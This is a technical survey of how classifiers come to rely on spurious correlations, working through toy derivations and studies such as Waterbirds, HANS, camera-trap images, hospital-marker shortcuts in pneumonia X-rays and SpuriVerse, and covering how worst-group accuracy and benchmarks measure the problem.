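**Geometric skew** arises because a classifier needs larger weights to fit more cases. The weights probably have to grow because a larger group contains more unusual cases. Training a linear classifier for a very long time leads to the "max-margin" solution, which has the smallest weights that give every training case a score of at least 1 for the right label.

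Suppose the classifier adds a shape score and a ground score, with the ground scored +1 for grass and −1 for sand. A clearly visible cow has a shape score of 1 or more, and a half-hidden cow has 0.2. Half-hidden cows are rare, so the training set has some among its thousands of cows on grass but none among its few cows on sand. Camels have the same scores with the signs reversed. Using the shape alone would take a weight of 5, because $5 \times 0.2 = 1$. With the ground as well, the hardest cases set these conditions:

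$$0.2\,w_{\text{shape}} + w_{\text{ground}} \geq 1, \qquad w_{\text{shape}} - w_{\text{ground}} \geq 1$$

The smallest weights that satisfy both are 1.67 for shape and 0.67 for ground. Their combined length, the square root of the sum of their squares, is 1.8 instead of 5. This classifier labels every training photograph correctly. But it gives a half-hidden cow on sand a score of 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33 and labels it a camel.

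Nagarajan and colleagues proved bounds on this effect. Let $r$ be the length of the core weights needed to fit only the minority cases, divided by the length needed to fit all cases. With the ground scored ±1, they showed that

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\leq\; w_{\text{ground}} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

In the example, $r = 1/5$, so the weight on the ground must lie between 0.11 and 4. As the minority groups shrink, $r$ approaches 0 and the lower bound approaches 1. When the minority cases are as hard to fit as the whole dataset, $r$ is 1 and the weight on the ground is zero.

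**Statistical skew** comes from the number of cases in each group and appears even without half-hidden cows. Suppose every animal has a shape score of exactly +1 or −1, and the ground matches the label in a share $p$ of cases. The max-margin classifier then ignores the ground. But training adjusts the weights gradually, and at the start every case has the same loss and the same influence on them. The push on the shape weight is 1 and the push on the ground weight is

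$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

For $p = 0.95$ this is 0.9, so the ground weight begins at 90% of the shape weight. Later updates favour the minority cases, whose losses are higher, but by then all the losses are small and the weights change slowly. With a loss of $e^{-\text{score}}$ and very small steps, the ground weight at training time $t$ is

$$w_{\text{ground}}(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1 + 2pt}{1 + 2(1-p)t}$$

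The ground weight levels off at 1.47, half of the ground's log-odds, while the shape weight keeps growing logarithmically. The ratio of ground weight to shape weight therefore falls slowly, from 0.37 at time 100 to 0.18 at time 10,000 and 0.11 at time 1,000,000. A classifier stopped at time 10,000 classifies every training case correctly, but it would misclassify a new cow on sand with a shape score below 0.18.

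*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar condition for a simplified model of a network. The network learns the shortcut faster early in training if $\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$, where $s$ marks the spurious feature and $c$ the core feature. If $\alpha$ is the share of cases in the majority groups, the factor $2\alpha - 1$ is the same as above.

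To separate the two skews in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, one in which a shortcut matched the label and one in which it contradicted the label. They repeated the matching copy until it was ten times as large. Repeating images adds no harder cases, so it leaves the geometry unchanged. Networks trained on the 10:1 data still relied more on the shortcut than networks trained on the balanced data, both for handwritten digits and for small photographs with a coloured line.

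They showed that linear classifiers trained on these easy tasks don't rely on the shortcut when both skews are absent. They don't claim this for real photographs, where the core feature may be noisy or complex and other causes can contribute to reliance on the shortcut.

### Model size and memorised exceptions

A very large network can fit every training case, including the exceptions to the rule it has learned. It fits the exceptions by memorising details, such as random noise in an image, that do not help with new cases. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that training such a network tends towards the solution that requires memorising the fewest cases.

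In the two-feature example with 10,000 photographs, a model that classifies by the ground has to memorise only 500 exceptions, compared with 2,000 for a model that classifies by shape. Those 500 are exactly the minority groups, so the model that uses the ground gets them right in training but gets new photographs from those groups wrong.

Sagawa and colleagues made this precise for a linear model with one core feature, one shortcut and a large number of noise features. With enough noise features, the noise in one case is almost unrelated to the noise in any other, so the model can fit a single case by giving weight to that case's noise. Each memorised case adds to the total size of the weights, and training favours small weights. If the model uses a precise shortcut, the squared size grows with the number of minority cases. If it uses a noisy core feature, the squared size grows with the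 total number of cases. They proved that for a sufficiently large model and a majority share of at least 99.95%, among other conditions, worst-group accuracy is at most one third. (Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.)

Their simulations used a less extreme majority share of 90%, with 3,000 cases and a core feature much noisier than the shortcut. The best small model had a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, while the largest models levelled off at around 45%, despite better average accuracy. Larger models did better on the worst group when the groups were equally large, or when the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise. The harm from size appeared only when the majority groups were large enough and the shortcut was precise enough relative to the core feature. On photographs of celebrities, worst-group accuracy for hair colour similarly fell from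 74.4% in the smallest network to below 40% in the largest.

Sagawa and colleagues weighted the training cases in these comparisons so that each group counted equally. With these weights, a small model that uses the shortcut has a high weighted training loss because it can't memorise the minority cases it gets wrong, so training leads it towards the core feature. A large model can reduce all its training errors to zero even if it uses the shortcut, and in their linear setting the weights then make no difference to the final solution. Under ordinary training, without the weights, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size, so the comparisons don't show that a developer can avoid shortcuts just by training a smaller model. Sagawa and colleagues also note that larger models had proved more robust to some other kinds of distribution shift.

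### Regularisation and the test score

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) examines ordinary training without group weights. Its main model is linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of many core and shortcut features. The label depends only on the core features and noise. Training may include a ridge penalty, which keeps the weights small by adding $\lambda$ times their squared size to the average loss.

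They measured reliance by replacing a case's core features with those of an unrelated case while keeping its shortcut features. In an image, this would mean replacing a boat with a truck and keeping the background. If the model ignores the background, the covariance between its output and the original label, "boat", is then zero.

Without a penalty, and with more training cases than features, this covariance is zero on average over the noise in the labels, because the regression estimates the shortcut's effect with the core features held fixed, and in this model that effect is zero. A penalty changes the result because it is larger for one large weight than for two smaller ones, so training spreads the weight over correlated features. The table shows this for one core feature and one shortcut that match in 95% of cases (a correlation of 0.9), with unlimited data and a label that the core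 feature determines exactly.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Weight on core feature | Weight on shortcut | Covariance measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

In the last row, the covariance is small because the penalty has shrunk every prediction towards zero. The model still gives the shortcut almost as much weight as the core feature, so a small covariance doesn't always mean that the model favours the core feature.

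A developer usually picks the penalty that gives the lowest loss on held-out data. When labels are noisy and data are limited, some penalty improves predictions because it stops the weights from fitting the noise. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, with enough cases per feature and uncorrelated core features of equal variance, the best penalty for data from the same source lies in a range where the model relies on the shortcut and does so more as the penalty grows. Tuning the penalty on a random held-out set therefore produces a model that uses the shortcut, although training without a penalty would have avoided this.

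Bombari and Mondelli also defined simplicity for features made of many numbers. A shortcut is simple if it varies mainly in a few directions, as a background does when all its pixels turn blue together. Their upper bound on a model's reliance on the shortcut rises as the shortcut varies more along its main direction, and falls as it varies more among cases with the same core features. When they altered the backgrounds in photographs of boats and trucks to spread the variation more evenly across directions, the models relied on the backgrounds less, as predicted.

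Large models can behave as if they had a penalty even when the developer sets none. Bombari and Mondelli proved this for a "random features" model, a wide network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the last. When the first layer has many more units than there are training cases, the model's predictions approach those of linear regression with a positive penalty. The size of this penalty depends on the activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input. In simulations with 800 features and 2,000 cases, a common S-shaped curve gave a penalty of about 0.05 and the model clearly relied on the shortcut, while an almost straight curve gave 0.005 and the model hardly relied on it. A fully trained two-layer network also relied on shortcuts without a penalty, which fits the theory, although their proof does not cover such networks.

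The theory covers a limited kind of learning. The linear regression results assume normally distributed data and a label that is a weighted sum of core features. The random features model cannot build new features during training, and because it is equivalent to linear regression, it can't learn how "not" changes the meaning of "good".

### When the shortcut is learned first

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied this kind of combination in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. XOR, or "exclusive or", is a rule that depends on whether two inputs differ. The labels of the short reviews with "good", "bad" and "not" follow such a rule.

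Their inputs consist of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The first two determine the label by XOR, the third is a shortcut that contradicts the label in a share $q$ of cases, and the rest are noise. They trained both layers of a two-layer network by stochastic gradient descent, updating the weights after each small batch of new cases. Earlier work had shown that such a network can learn XOR from slightly more than $d$ cases ($d$ times a power of $\log d$) when there is no shortcut.

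The proof tracks the weights through training. In a very short opening phase, each unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. After that, the shortcut weight grows exponentially. The XOR weights can grow exponentially too, but their initial updates are smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, because neither input alone correlates with the label. By the time the XOR weights might catch up, the network classifies the majority cases correctly and confidently. Those cases then have small losses and produce only small updates, so the XOR weights nearly stop growing.

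As $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% in the majority groups and 0% in the minority groups. By then, the network has seen enough examples that it could have learned XOR if the shortcut had been absent. This effect goes further than statistical skew, where training also strongly reinforces the core feature from the start.

For the proof, however, the minority share has to shrink towards zero faster than $1/\log d$. LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only simulations and a simplified calculation for a fixed share. In the calculation, which follows a single unit, the shortcut stops growing when the network's log-odds reach

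$$\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

For $q = 0.05$ this is 2.94, the same log-odds as the ground in the first example. The XOR weight then grows exponentially at a rate of $2q(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$. If it starts at 0.01, it overtakes the shortcut after a training time of about 18 when minority cases make up 5% of the data, 59 when they make up 1% and 404 when they make up 0.1%. (Training time here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.)

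The simulations, which used 100 inputs, broadly agree with this. When the minority share was large enough, the network eventually classified both groups correctly. By then some of its units used the core feature, XOR, but others still used the shortcut.

Because every batch is new, the network cannot memorise exceptions, so the proof leaves out the effect that Sagawa and colleagues describe. The network also starts from random weights, whereas developers often start from one already trained on a large collection of images. Such a network may have units that respond to animal shapes, which would make the core feature easier to learn than these theories assume.

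### Properties of a dataset that predict reliance

**Strength of the correlation.** Every account above predicts that a model will rely more on a shortcut that matches the label more often. If the match between ground and animal rose from 95% to 99%, the ground's log-odds would rise to 4.60, and overruling it would take four agreeing core features instead of three. A developer can calculate the match rate from the counts in each group.

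Linear pieces and directions of variation measure a feature's simplicity in artificial data or particular models. A practical substitute is to train one small model briefly to predict the shortcut, such as grass or sand, and another to predict the label, using photographs in which all four combinations of label and background are equally common. If the first model learns much faster, the shortcut is probably the simpler feature for larger models of the same type too.

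When the core feature is noisy, the shortcut is more useful to an ideal learner, and a large network that doesn't use the shortcut has more cases to memorise. For example, if people who look only at the animal often disagree about the label, a model will probably rely on the background.

**Size of the minority groups.** Collecting ten times as many photographs from the same sources would raise the number of cows on sand from 150 to 1,500 but leave their share of the data unchanged. By the compression account, the extra cases could make a complex but accurate core feature worth learning. If the core feature is noisy, the extra cases would not help an ideal learner, because the learner's choice depends only on each group's share of the data.

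The cow photographs have most of the properties that favour a shortcut. The ground matches the animal 97% of the time, colour is simpler than shape, and each minority group has only 150 cases. The hospital marker is also simple, but it points to the wrong answer on 34% of X-rays. Its log-odds are at most 0.75, compared with 2.20 for a reading of the lungs that is right 90% of the time. In an ideal learner, the marker would therefore never overrule such a reading. It would decide the answer mainly on X-rays where the lungs are hard to read, so a developer should look for its influence there first.

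## Measuring accuracy where the correlation fails

A developer who suspects that a model relies on the ground to tell cows from camels has to test it on cows on sand and camels on grass. The developer first names the shortcut and records its value for every test case, then groups the cases by label and shortcut and reports the accuracy for each group. Finally, the developer tests the model on separate data where the correlation is absent or reversed, such as photographs from another region, because using the model in a new place can change more than the proportions of the groups.

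### Average and worst-group accuracy

If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the test cases and the model gets a share $a_g$ of that group right, then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g p_g\, a_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g a_g$$

Suppose a model is right on 99% of the majority cases, which make up 95% of the data, and on 60% of the rest. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 97%, although it misclassifies two out of five minority cases. The same model gets a very different average when the mix of groups changes:

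| Share of cases where the shortcut is right | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 97% |
| 50%, correlation absent | 80% |
| 5%, correlation reversed | 62% |

If the accuracy within each group stays the same, worst-group accuracy is the lowest average that any mix of those groups can produce, which is 60% here. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) builds on this property. An unfamiliar breed of cow or a different camera could still reduce accuracy below 60%, because these change the cases inside a group.

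A low worst-group accuracy doesn't always come from a shortcut. If the model misclassifies 40% of the cows on sand and 38% of the cows on grass, the sand makes little difference, and cows may be hard to recognise on any background. The developer therefore has to compare accuracy between groups that share a label.

### Correlations that people built into a dataset

Sagawa and colleagues made a dataset called Waterbirds to study a shortcut of known strength. They cut birds out of an existing photograph collection and pasted each one onto a picture of either water or forest. The label is "waterbird" for species such as gulls and mallards and "landbird" for the others. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background.

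Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. If those are 5% of the waterbird images, the rest show roughly 1,060 waterbirds on water, 3,490 landbirds on land and 180 landbirds on water.

The researchers chose each background based on the type of bird, so the causal graph is bird type → background. The correlation this design creates isn't spurious by Pearl's definition, because the label influences the background, as pneumonia influences fever. The background is still a shortcut, because anyone could break the correlation by pasting the birds onto different backgrounds.

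Sagawa and colleagues used ordinary training to adapt ResNet50, a standard image network that had already learned from other photographs. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test images but only 60.0% in its worst group. On the training images it was right 100% of the time in every group, so checking the groups in the training data would have revealed nothing. They also tried ordinary training with a much stronger penalty on large weights, and with a single pass through the data instead of 300:

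| Ordinary training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings, 300 passes | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| One pass | 93.8% | 6.7% |

The average accuracies differ by 3.5 points and the worst-group accuracies by 53. A developer who looked only at the average might well accept the last model because it is much cheaper to train.

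Unlike the training set, the test set shows half of each kind of bird on each background, which makes the accuracy figures for the rare groups more reliable. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 5,794 test images. With the training proportions, only about 68 would be waterbirds on land, compared with perhaps 680 in the balanced set. Sagawa and colleagues calculated the 97.3% average by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. An unweighted average over the same test images would be lower, so two average accuracies on Waterbirds are comparable only if they use the same weights.

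They found similar gaps in data they had not constructed. When models predicted hair colour in CelebA, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, even though the smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 training images. For MNLI, they grouped sentence pairs by label and by whether they contained words such as "never". Average accuracy was 82.5% and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%.

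Another cue in MNLI is word overlap between the two sentences, rather than any particular word. When every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second often follows from the first. But "the nurse thanked the pilot" doesn't imply "the pilot thanked the nurse". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs that support the rule that overlap means entailment and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence has a negation that the second lacks, so a model could get those right by adding a crude rule about negation, without learning to use word order.

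As with "never", the causal graph is probably requested label → choice of words, because a worker asked to write a sentence that follows from another can reuse its words. McCoy and colleagues suspect that any dataset collected this way would have the same gap. The correlation again comes from dataset design, though part of it is legitimate.

To test the rule, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. It covers three versions of the cue, and each version gives the right answer for half of its pairs. They trained BERT, one of the best language models at the time, on MNLI and then tested it on HANS. Its accuracy on MNLI's own test set was 84%.

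| Where the second sentence's words come from | Cue is right | Cue is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the first sentence | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken stretch of it | 99% | 4% |
| A complete phrase or clause of it | 98% | 16% |

BERT's average accuracy over the six groups is about 55%, close to the 50% that guessing would give. But guessing would give about 50% in every group, while BERT scored far above that when the cue was right and far below it when the cue was wrong. Three older kinds of model showed the same pattern.

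BERT might have failed because it could not tell who did what to whom. McCoy and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main reason, because earlier work found that BERT is good at matching verbs to their subjects. The high scores in the middle column are not evidence either way, since a model that always answers "follows" would get 100% there.

### Correlations that come from a place

In the camera-trap study by Beery and colleagues, the likely causal graph is species ← location → background. Each site has its own mix of animals and its own scenery, so location is a common cause that makes species and background correlated. People's taste has almost no effect on which images are taken, because heat or movement triggers the cameras.

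Beery and colleagues trained on 13,553 images and tested on 15,827 from the same ten locations and 23,275 from the nine new ones. They tested on both whole images and images cropped to the animal, and left out images without animals.

| | Error at training locations | Error at new locations | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points |

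Cropping removed about half of the increase in error, but it should have removed nearly all of it if the classifier's only problem were a reliance on scenery. The remaining half could come from lighting, camera angle or the strip of background left inside the crop. We can't attribute all of the removed half to scenery either, because cropping also makes a distant animal larger and easier to recognise at any location. Measured as a ratio, the gap grew with cropping, from 2.2 times the original error to 2.4 times.

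Beery and colleagues did not name a shortcut or divide the photographs into groups, so their results don't show how much of the increase in error comes from reliance on the background. They chose sites in one region to keep the animal species the same. *WildIng* (2026) pairs these photographs with others from the Serengeti to study the larger shift between continents.

The metal markers in the earlier hospital examples come from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), a study in which the researchers could separate the shortcut from other changes. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana.

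Accuracy is a poor measure when so few patients are ill, since always answering "no" would be right on 99% of the Indiana X-rays. Zech and colleagues used the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They trained one network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH together:

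| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH, pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The pooled result is better than the result at either hospital, which can happen because pneumonia was much more common in the X-rays from Mount Sinai than in those from NIH. If the pooled test set had the same illness rates as the full data, about 92% of its X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of those without. So in roughly 73% of the pairs that the AUC compares, the ill patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, and recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

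The fall in AUC from 0.931 to 0.815 overstates how much worse the network is at detecting pneumonia in Indiana. At Mount Sinai alone, where identifying the hospital doesn't help, its AUC was already 0.805. It also did better in Indiana than networks trained on NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756), although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the uncertainty ranges overlap. A large gap between two test scores shows that the first score was misleading, but the model may still be the best one available for the new hospital.

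Zech and colleagues then varied the correlation between hospital and pneumonia. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital. Each set had a pneumonia rate of 5%, but the split of cases between the two hospitals differed from set to set.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
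| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This experiment is better evidence than the comparison between hospitals, because the researchers changed the correlation and tried to keep everything else the same. The more strongly the hospital predicted illness, the better the network did on X-rays from those hospitals, but it did no better on X-rays from Indiana. It may have done worse there, but this is less certain because Indiana had only 39 cases and the 95% ranges overlap, at 0.65 to 0.82 for the balanced set and 0.55 to 0.73 for the 9.9% / 0.1% set.

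The hospital is probably a common cause of the marker and pneumonia (marker ← hospital → pneumonia). But part of the hospital's effect on the label comes from how the X-rays were labelled. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility, which raised the hospital's recorded rate.

Covering the markers would not have removed the shortcut. A network trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. In a sample of NIH images, about 73% of the regions were each enough on their own to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency-department X-rays from ward X-rays every time. The two departments used different makes of scanner, and the pneumonia rate was 32.8% in the emergency department and 41.1% on the wards.

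Performance can also drop without a change of hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, tested a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from the first year of the pandemic and 0.67 on a set from the same institution that ran almost a year longer. The virus, the patients and the treatment changed in that time, so the drop alone isn't evidence of a shortcut.

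*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* describes a more specific check. The researchers changed which patients counted as positive in a set of X-rays from a hospital in Leeds. One version also counted people with other kinds of pneumonia. A model that scores better under that definition has probably learned to detect pneumonia in general.

### Models trained on data that nobody can list

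These older demonstrations all use a model trained for one task on data the researchers could inspect. A vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, learns from a vast collection of web data in which nobody can count the groups. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore started from the models' mistakes.

GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and got 11,225 wrong. It then flagged 1,717 of these mistakes as possibly caused by a misleading cue, and human reviewers accepted 194 of those. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the model's answer is that it is raining.

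For each remaining question, the researchers used an image generator to make ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a question if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the cue. They published the resulting 124 questions, each with its ten pictures containing the cue, as a benchmark called SpuriVerse.

They then tested 15 models. The table gives four of them, along with their accuracy on randomly chosen questions from the same sources.

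| Model | Original images with the cue | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original images, partly because the researchers chose questions that GPT-4o had already answered incorrectly. That makes GPT-4o's score of 15.3% unsurprising, and questions that one model gets wrong are often hard for others too. Comparing these questions with ordinary ones therefore mixes the effect of the cue with the difficulty of the questions.

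The generated images are more informative for models that had no part in choosing the questions, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The accuracy of both was at least 35 points lower than on ordinary questions. Comparing each model's accuracy on the generated images with and without the cue would better isolate the cue's effect, since only the cue is meant to differ. SpuriVerse also doesn't measure how often such mistakes happen in normal use, because 124 questions out of 55,911 is a lower bound that depends on what GPT-4o and the reviewers noticed. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not hold for current ones.

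Yang and colleagues use "spurious correlation" more broadly than the causal definition allows. Their umbrella example is causal, because rain makes people carry umbrellas. In the largest SpuriVerse category, which has 37% of the questions, one striking object in the image draws the model away from the subject of the question. That may be a failure of attention rather than a learned correlation, which is hard to check without the training data.

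### Small groups, single runs and tuning

Minority groups are small, so their measured accuracy is uncertain. For a true accuracy $a$ and $n$ independent test cases, the 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With 50 cases and an accuracy of 80%, this is 11 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 680 cases.

Taking the minimum of the group accuracies also biases the estimate downward. Suppose that a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of four groups, and that the test set has 50 cases from each. The lowest of the four measured accuracies will be about 74% on average, purely by chance. A developer who reports only this number would wrongly conclude that the model is weaker on one group. The error shrinks with more test cases per group and grows with the number of groups.

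Chance in training also affects how well a model does where the correlation fails. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. Accuracy on MNLI's own held-out data stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, like the nurse and the pilot, it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. MNLI accuracy gave almost no indication of which models would do well on the swapped pairs. A single training run is therefore weak evidence about a training method, although it can be enough to reject the model it produced.

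Developers may also choose settings, such as the penalty and the number of passes, using the same test groups whose accuracy they later report. Suppose someone tries 20 settings that all have a true accuracy of 80% on a minority group, and picks the one that does best on 50 test cases. If the settings make unrelated errors, the winner will score about 90% on those cases. A separate validation set avoids this inflation, but it must also contain the minority groups. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the Waterbirds validation set, as they did the test set, but note that a developer would usually have a skewed one. A skewed set of the same size, 1,199 images, would have only about 14 waterbirds on land.

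Beery and colleagues had a similar aid. They used pictures from one extra new location to decide when to stop training, and excluded that location from the final test. Their error of 41% at new locations is a fair estimate for a developer who has labelled pictures from one new location, but it may be too low for a developer who has none.

Such choices can change which method seems best. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argued in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that a training method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings. When they compared methods under the same rules on seven collections of images, none clearly beat carefully tuned ordinary training. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported in earlier papers to inconsistent evaluation. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*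 (2023) notes that the usual rules don't specify which pre-trained network a researcher may start from. If that network has already learned from images like the test images, the test doesn't really measure accuracy on new data.

### Benchmarks that reverse no correlation

A test on new data measures reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. Researchers disagree about how many standard tests meet this condition.

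In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line once they stretched the scale near 0% and 100%. The line accounted for 98% of the variation between models on satellite images from later years, measured in the worst-performing region, and 99.6% on a new version of ImageNet's test set. The models were less accurate on the shifted data, but their ranking stayed nearly the same. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data mostly moved it along the line.

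If shortcuts were important in these tests, we might expect the line to slope downwards instead, because a model that relied more on the shortcut would gain accuracy on familiar data and lose it on shifted data. One reading of the results is that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice, and that developers can mostly concentrate on ordinary accuracy.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) reject this reading in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that in many popular benchmarks, no spurious correlation shifts in a way that would hurt a model relying on it. Ordinary training often scores best on these benchmarks, and they attribute this to the choice of test data. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, derived that a test is useful only if the non-causal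 correlation reverses, or at least becomes much weaker, in the new data.

The cow photographs show how much weaker. Suppose the animal's shape gives the right answer in 80% of photographs everywhere, while the ground does so in 95% of the training photographs and $m$% of the shifted ones. A model that goes by the ground in a randomly chosen share $s$ of photographs and by the shape in the rest has these accuracies, in per cent:

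$$\text{familiar data: } 80 + 15s, \qquad \text{shifted data: } 80 + (m - 80)s$$

If $m$ is 85, both accuracies rise with $s$, so the points slope upwards and the model that relies entirely on the ground is the best on both tests. A benchmark that weakens a correlation can therefore lower the score of every model that relies on it and still rank the model that relies on it most in first place. Relying on the ground does not lower either accuracy until $m$ falls below 80, the accuracy of the shape. At 50, the model that uses only the ground loses 45 points and the one that uses only the shape loses none.

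It also matters whether the training data already contain the reversal. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that, on coloured digits, standard methods did well when colour and label were related as in training but poorly when that relationship was reversed. When the researchers added training data with the reversed relationship, accuracy in the worst case came much closer to the typical case.

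However, an upward slope does not prove that a benchmark lacks a harmful shortcut, because models also differ in general skill, and a better-trained model may improve on every group at once. The three versions of ordinary training on Waterbirds rank in the same order by average accuracy as by worst-group accuracy, although the background plainly misleads all three. Miller and colleagues compared models of very unequal skill, which could hide smaller differences in how much the models relied on shortcuts.

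Average accuracy over a whole test set can hide failures caused by spurious correlations. Models that are more accurate on data like their training data usually do better on out-of-distribution test sets too. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for images on which this trend fails. They report finding subsets, in some cases over half of the test set, on which the more accurate models did worse. One objection is that a search for such images will always find some, including mislabelled ones, since a better model disagrees with wrong labels more often. Salaudeen and colleagues answer part of this objection by reporting that the images in a subset share a theme, which random label errors would not produce.

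A downward slope can have other causes. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data can produce one if the inputs also contain many irrelevant features. A model can use those features to memorise the wrong labels, and it then makes errors when the features change.

The clearest exception to the line that Miller and colleagues found was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which the model has to detect breast cancer. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), the training images come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth, and models may rely on traces of how each hospital stained its slides. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. A hospital choosing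 among these models would have to test them on its own slides, because their accuracy on images from the training hospitals is the same.

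## Finding shortcuts that nobody has labelled

A developer can compare cows on sand with cows on grass only after someone has identified the ground as a possible shortcut and recorded it for every test case. Most datasets have no such record, so the developer has to find out which attributes of the inputs correlate with the label and which of those the model uses.

Statistics about the dataset can show the correlations, but not which of them the model uses. Suppose that every cow in a collection stands on grass under a grey sky, and every camel stands on sand under a blue one. Ground and sky predict the label equally well, so one network trained on these photographs could rely on the ground and another on the sky, even though the correlations in the data are the same for both. A network may also ignore a strong correlation because an easier feature already separates the labels, as in the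 experiments of Shah and colleagues.

### Inspecting and grouping the errors

The easiest way to study the model is to look for common features in the cases it gets wrong. If there are thousands, a program can group them by similarity, for example by comparing the numbers the network computes for each image just before its final answer. If one group consists mostly of cows on beaches, sand may be causing the errors.

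*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) automates the search for shortcuts. For each label, the method collects one set of images that the model misclassifies or nearly misclassifies, and another of training images that the model classifies correctly with the most confidence. One AI model captions both sets, and another uses the differences to propose possible shortcuts, which the method then tests by editing images. The shortcuts it confirmed included the background on Waterbirds and gender on CelebA. In one run, Alavi scored the method's output against keywords fixed in advance. The method counted as naming the known shortcut on four of five datasets under a lenient rule, but on only two under a strict rule, mostly because of mismatched plurals.

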